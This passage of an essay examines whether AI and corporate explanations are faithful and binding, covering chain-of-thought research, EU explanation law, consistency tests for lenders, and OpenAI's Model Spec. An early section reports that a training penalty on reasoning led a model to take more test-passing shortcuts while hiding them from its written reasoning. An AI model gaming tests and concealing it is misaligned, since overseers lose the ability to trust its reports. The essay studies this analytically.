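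In three of the researchers' examples, which don't depend on these estimates, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction anyway. This resembles weakness of will, as when the manager admits that he should have turned the second applicant down. But the researchers asked for the report separately from the move, so the report may not have been in the model's input when it chose.

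The researchers also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a direction. Typically, its choice stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, they could identify a sentence that announced the choice, and in nearly all of them the choice had settled before that sentence, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The written reasoning still influenced the move, even though much of it came after the model had settled on one. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed the transplanted text.

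### Punishing the explanation

If written reasoning influences what a model does, developers might hope to improve its conduct by correcting its reasoning. Google has published evidence that this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

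According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase is a fair guide to how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

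In a comparable run where the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. That run was small and didn't produce any model that Google released, so the same penalty might have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere. Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

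Self-CTRL's explanation training also changes what a model writes about itself, but it rewards explanations for matching the model's behaviour. Google's accidental penalty applied to admissions of taking a shortcut, whether or not they were true. Similarly, if a company fined its managers for writing that they wanted someone cheaper, they would soon stop giving that reason in their letters, but some would still hire the cheapest applicant.

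## What a duty to give binding explanations would require

Fining managers for what they admit would mostly teach them to admit less. A legislature could instead require anyone who makes important decisions about other people to explain those decisions and stand by the explanations. But "standing by an explanation" can mean several things. Take a bank that refuses someone a loan and tells her that her income is too low. It might have any of these duties:

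- **Accuracy.** The bank must report what actually produced its decision.
- **Prediction.** The bank's explanation must help people work out how it will treat later applications.
- **Answerability.** If the bank later departs from its explanation, it must point to a relevant difference or take something back.

A bank could fulfil one of these duties and fail the others. If it awards loans by lottery and says so, its explanation is accurate, but nobody can use it to predict the next draw. If its software decides by postcode but its letters give income as the reason, the letters are inaccurate, though people may still be able to use them to predict most decisions, because income varies with postcode. A bank can also answer for its reasons without knowing what its software did, much as a judge who found legal grounds after reaching a result still has to defend them.

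### Breaches and who should answer for them

If the bank's letter gives income as a reason for its decision when income played no part, the bank breaches its duty of accuracy by sending the letter, even if nobody ever applies for a loan again. Later decisions can only help to prove the breach.

One surprising decision doesn't make an explanation useless, so a regulator would have to decide how much better people should predict the bank's decisions with the explanation than without it. The bank may also change its policy, but it would then owe a warning to the people it had turned down, just as the man who was unsure about the demonstration owed his friend one if his plans changed. Such a warning would matter a great deal to someone who had spent a year raising her income.

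Under a duty of answerability, the bank doesn't commit a breach just by departing from its explanation. It does if it can't account for the departure, or if it cites a difference that it then ignores in the next case. According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), one question an explanation may have to answer is why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The paper also gives the example of a bank, which may treat income as decisive but will seem less predictable and trustworthy if it relies on income to different degrees in similar cases.

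| Duty | What would breach it | Who should answer for the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The stated factor made no difference, or the letter left out one that did | The company that gave the explanation, which might then make a claim against its software supplier |
| Prediction | The explanation barely helps people predict decisions, or the company changes its policy without warning | The company that makes the decisions, and the developer if it changed the model without telling that company |
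| Answerability | The company neither points to a relevant difference nor takes anything back | The company that makes the decisions, because it can keep records and reopen cases |

### What current law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Companies that make such decisions must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", both when they collect their data and when someone asks. In many cases, they must also let people contest the decision. But the regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

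The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weighting, and it sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more.

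The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency must accurately, briefly and intelligibly describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation isn't enough. If the real assessment differed from the one it sent her, the agency must explain the difference too.

The judgment is less useful for prediction. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. She could use this to improve her chances, but only while the agency kept using the same method, which the judgment doesn't require.

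An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed checking the agency's account by, among other things, requiring the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have seen whether it treated other people as it claimed to have treated her. The CJEU did not make such a list a general requirement. It held that if a company objects that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

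The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Under Article 86, if a company or public body bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, someone affected by the decision can ask that company or body for an explanation. The explanation covers the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", as quoted in Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, those that assess people's creditworthiness.

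It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, which amended the Act's timetable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Article 86 was due to apply from that date, and the amendment did not postpone it. But under the amended Article 113, the rules that classify hiring and credit systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The right therefore seems to be in force already, but a company could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until December 2027.

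None of these provisions requires a company to follow its explanation in later cases. A bank could refuse one application and explain why accurately, then approve an identical one the next day and explain that accurately too. It might be breaking other laws, such as those against discrimination, but it would have respected both applicants' right to an explanation. US administrative law comes closer to answerability. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that a government agency adopting a new policy must publicly explain the change, although courts then largely defer to its decisions in particular cases.

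European law also divides responsibility between companies, which would make answerability difficult. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU treated a credit score as a decision in itself when another company "draws strongly" on it. So Dun & Bradstreet had to explain itself to CK, even though the phone operator had turned her down. Under Article 86, the duty would fall on the company using the system. If the operator later accepted someone with the same score, each company could hold the other responsible, because the agency calculates the scores and the operator chooses its customers.

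### An illustration: three loans

The lender and applicants in this example are invented. Each applicant has a low income (*l*) and a steady job (*j*). Ana has also missed a payment (*m*), and Ben has a guarantor (*g*), someone who will repay the loan if he can't.

| Applicant | Points against | Points in favour | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | *l*, *m* | *j* | Refused | Low income {*l*} |
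| Ben | *l* | *j*, *g* | Granted | Guarantor {*g*} |
| Carla | *l* | *j* | Granted | Steady job {*j*} |

Under Horty's test, two opposite decisions conflict when the reason stated for each was also present in the other case. Ben and Ana both have low incomes, but only Ben has a guarantor, so the lender may distinguish the two cases. The lender ranked {*j*} < {*l*} when it refused Ana, and lending to Ben adds {*l*} < {*g*}, which is compatible with the first ranking.

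Carla's loan does conflict with Ana's refusal. Both applicants had a low income and a steady job, but the lender refused Ana because of her low income and accepted Carla because of her steady job. It first ranked {*j*} < {*l*} and has now ranked {*l*} < {*j*}, so it is in breach unless it takes something back.

As with the manager's form letters, the lender could have accepted Carla if it had given Ana no reason, because Carla has never missed a payment. It could still try to make its decisions consistent, without reversing Ana's refusal, by telling her that her missed payment was also a reason. But the lender would be admitting that its letter was incomplete, and Ana may have spent the year working overtime when she should have been repairing her payment record. Otherwise the lender has to conclude that low income was not a good enough reason to refuse her, and look at her application again.

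The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested would commit the lender to different decisions. Suppose the lender had written to Ana, "With a higher income, you would have got the loan." By the same reasoning, the lender should then accept someone with an adequate income, a steady job and a missed payment. But the letter would leave open what the lender should do about Carla, who has a low income and no missed payments. The reason the lender actually gave covers Carla but not the applicant with an adequate income, so a letter would need both statements to cover both cases.

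The example also treats low income as something an applicant either has or lacks. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes a lender that unfairly requires a higher salary from one applicant than from another for the same credit. This lender could still pass the test by calling €2,000 a month low for Ana and adequate for somebody else. For the test to detect this, the lender would have to record the figures or decide in advance what counts as low.

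Software could run these checks before any letters went out. If a lender refuses 500 people a day and accepts another 500, there are 250,000 pairs to compare, which is little work for a computer. But Horty's test compares only the reasons the lender states, so a lender whose letters were consistent but false would pass. Someone would have to check accuracy separately, for example by resubmitting Ana's application with a higher income.

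### The costs of standing by an explanation

Suppose the lender's early letters gave self-employment as a reason for refusal, and the lender later learns from its records that self-employed people repay as reliably as anyone. A duty to follow its old reasons would force it to keep repeating the mistake. Answerability is less rigid, because the lender may drop the reason if it announces the change. But the announcement could prompt everyone it had refused on that ground to apply again, and a lender expecting ten thousand new applications might prefer to keep the bad reason. A law could reduce this temptation by requiring the lender to reconsider only recent refusals. That would disadvantage people who applied earlier, though they would be no better off if the lender never admitted its mistake.

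A company that has to stand by its reasons also has a motive to give ones that commit it to little, just as courts sometimes stay silent to keep their freedom in later cases. The lender might refer to an applicant's "overall profile", which gives no guidance on what to look for in the next application. Or it might list all twenty items on the form, which would bind it only if a later applicant were at least as weak in every respect. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting was no more useful, because CK couldn't learn from it what had counted against her.

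A regulator could respond by asking for the shortest list of factors that the lender considers sufficient for refusal. This works well for Ana. But if twenty small factors added up to a refusal, and no handful of them would have been enough, a short list would be false. The lender would then have to choose between an accurate explanation that commits it to little and a more binding one that is inaccurate. It could avoid the choice by using a simpler model, which might be worse at predicting who will repay.

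New versions of a model cause another problem, because they may weigh applications differently from the version that produced the old letters. This is a good reason to place the duty on the lender. Before switching, the lender can run its stored applications through the new version and see which results change, but it can't always correct them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that developers have few ways to change a model's behaviour besides retraining it, and that the effects of adjusting its internal parts are hard to foresee. The lender may therefore have to send the conflicting cases to an employee. If the new version is more accurate, following the old letters would also mean refusing people who would have repaid. It would be better to announce a change of policy, as a US agency must.

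A lender can also apply a bad reason consistently. One that refused everybody from a certain district, and gave the district as its reason, would pass Horty's test every time. Its honesty would at least let people know what to object to, but a duty of consistency would not support their objection. A less honest lender might give a respectable reason that happened to exclude the same people. Statistics on its decisions could reveal this even if every letter looked reasonable. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in US disputes about jobs and housing, evidence that a process disproportionately excludes people of a particular race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain itself.

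### Whether people should have a right to explanation

Some philosophers think statistics and similar checks make a right to explanation unnecessary. Taylor argues that a right must be important enough to justify the burden it places on others. People want explanations so that they can judge whether a decision was fair, change their circumstances to get a better result, or find out whether a system harms society. Taylor thinks these purposes often require information that is difficult or impossible to extract from an opaque system, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead.

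Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject three versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public power needs a public justification, and a right to a general account of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They see no good grounds for demanding more justification of automated decisions than of similar policies in other areas. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a particular decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

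The three loans are a case of this kind. An auditor who saw only the outcomes would have no reason to question them, since Ana had missed a payment and Carla hadn't. The conflict appears only when we compare the reasons. It is hard to know how rare such cases are, because nobody can count them unless companies record their reasons. But Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that a regulator might demand those records without giving every applicant a right to an explanation. The regulator would probably catch more conflicts than applicants would, since Ana will never see Carla's file.

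A regulator's records wouldn't tell Ana how to improve her next application, though. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right on what people need to look after their own interests. As Buijsman describes the argument, people need to navigate systems of rules to reach their goals, and to hold others to account for mistakes and unfairness. The first need supports a duty of prediction, and the second supports accuracy and answerability.

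Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that explanations from machines may do more harm than good. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, to give people a fair chance to contest it, to respect the people involved as agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Reasons serve these purposes largely by restraining human judgment. An official who knows she will have to explain herself takes more care and worries about her reputation. Because a program has no such worries, they think its explanations fail at the first three purposes. Such explanations do strengthen authority, which is dangerous because people may accept a bad decision if it comes with a persuasive explanation.

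This is a good objection to explanations that have no consequences for a company. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention that reasons also serve as a precedent that binds the decision-maker, and a duty of answerability would make the company's reasons bind it in this way. Its software still wouldn't worry about anything, but the people who buy, test and keep using the software would, because they would have to reopen Ana's case if its letters contradicted each other.

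Buijsman defends explanation partly on the critics' own terms, arguing that accurate systems don't guarantee good outcomes. In one study he cites, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Those whose system was right 85% of the time put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time. In another study, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, mainly because they tended to stick to their first answer when the advice differed.

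Explanations might help people decide when to rely on a system, but Buijsman admits that the evidence is limited. In most experiments, telling people which factors influenced a system's output hardly improved their decisions. It didn't help them predict the system's outputs either, so he concludes that they hadn't really received an explanation. Explanations designed for the task worked better in a few studies. He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better outcomes, the argument from outcomes favours using it.

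Buijsman's solution is to require an explanation of the decision rather than of the software. In one design he recommends, an insurer's AI system pays claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance so that a person can explain every refusal. Buijsman thinks nobody needs an explanation of an approved claim. Answerability makes this less clear, because someone whose claim an employee has refused may want to know why the system paid her neighbour's.

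The insurer could deal with this by treating each automatic payment like a decision without a stated reason, as if it rested on everything in the claim's favour. An employee's refusal would then conflict with a payment only if the refused claim had all the strengths of the paid one and the grounds for refusal also applied to the paid one. The insurer could check for this without knowing how its system works.

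### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also publish statements about how their models should behave in general. One is OpenAI's Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it is more like Anscombe's shopping list than the detective's record. If a model deceives a user, the model's conduct is at fault rather than the document, and we know to ask OpenAI about it. But the document doesn't explain particular decisions, so a user could check a model's behavior against it without learning why the model refused her request. OpenAI can also revise the document, as it did in October.

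In the same revision, OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. That may well be right, but it is easier to show that a model has broken a detailed rule than that it has shown too little care. When two of the values conflict, OpenAI can defend a wide range of responses by saying that one mattered more. It would commit itself to more if it published its verdicts on difficult cases, with reasons. If it said that honesty outweighed care in one conversation, and a model later told a comforting lie in another, users could ask what was different about the second conversation.
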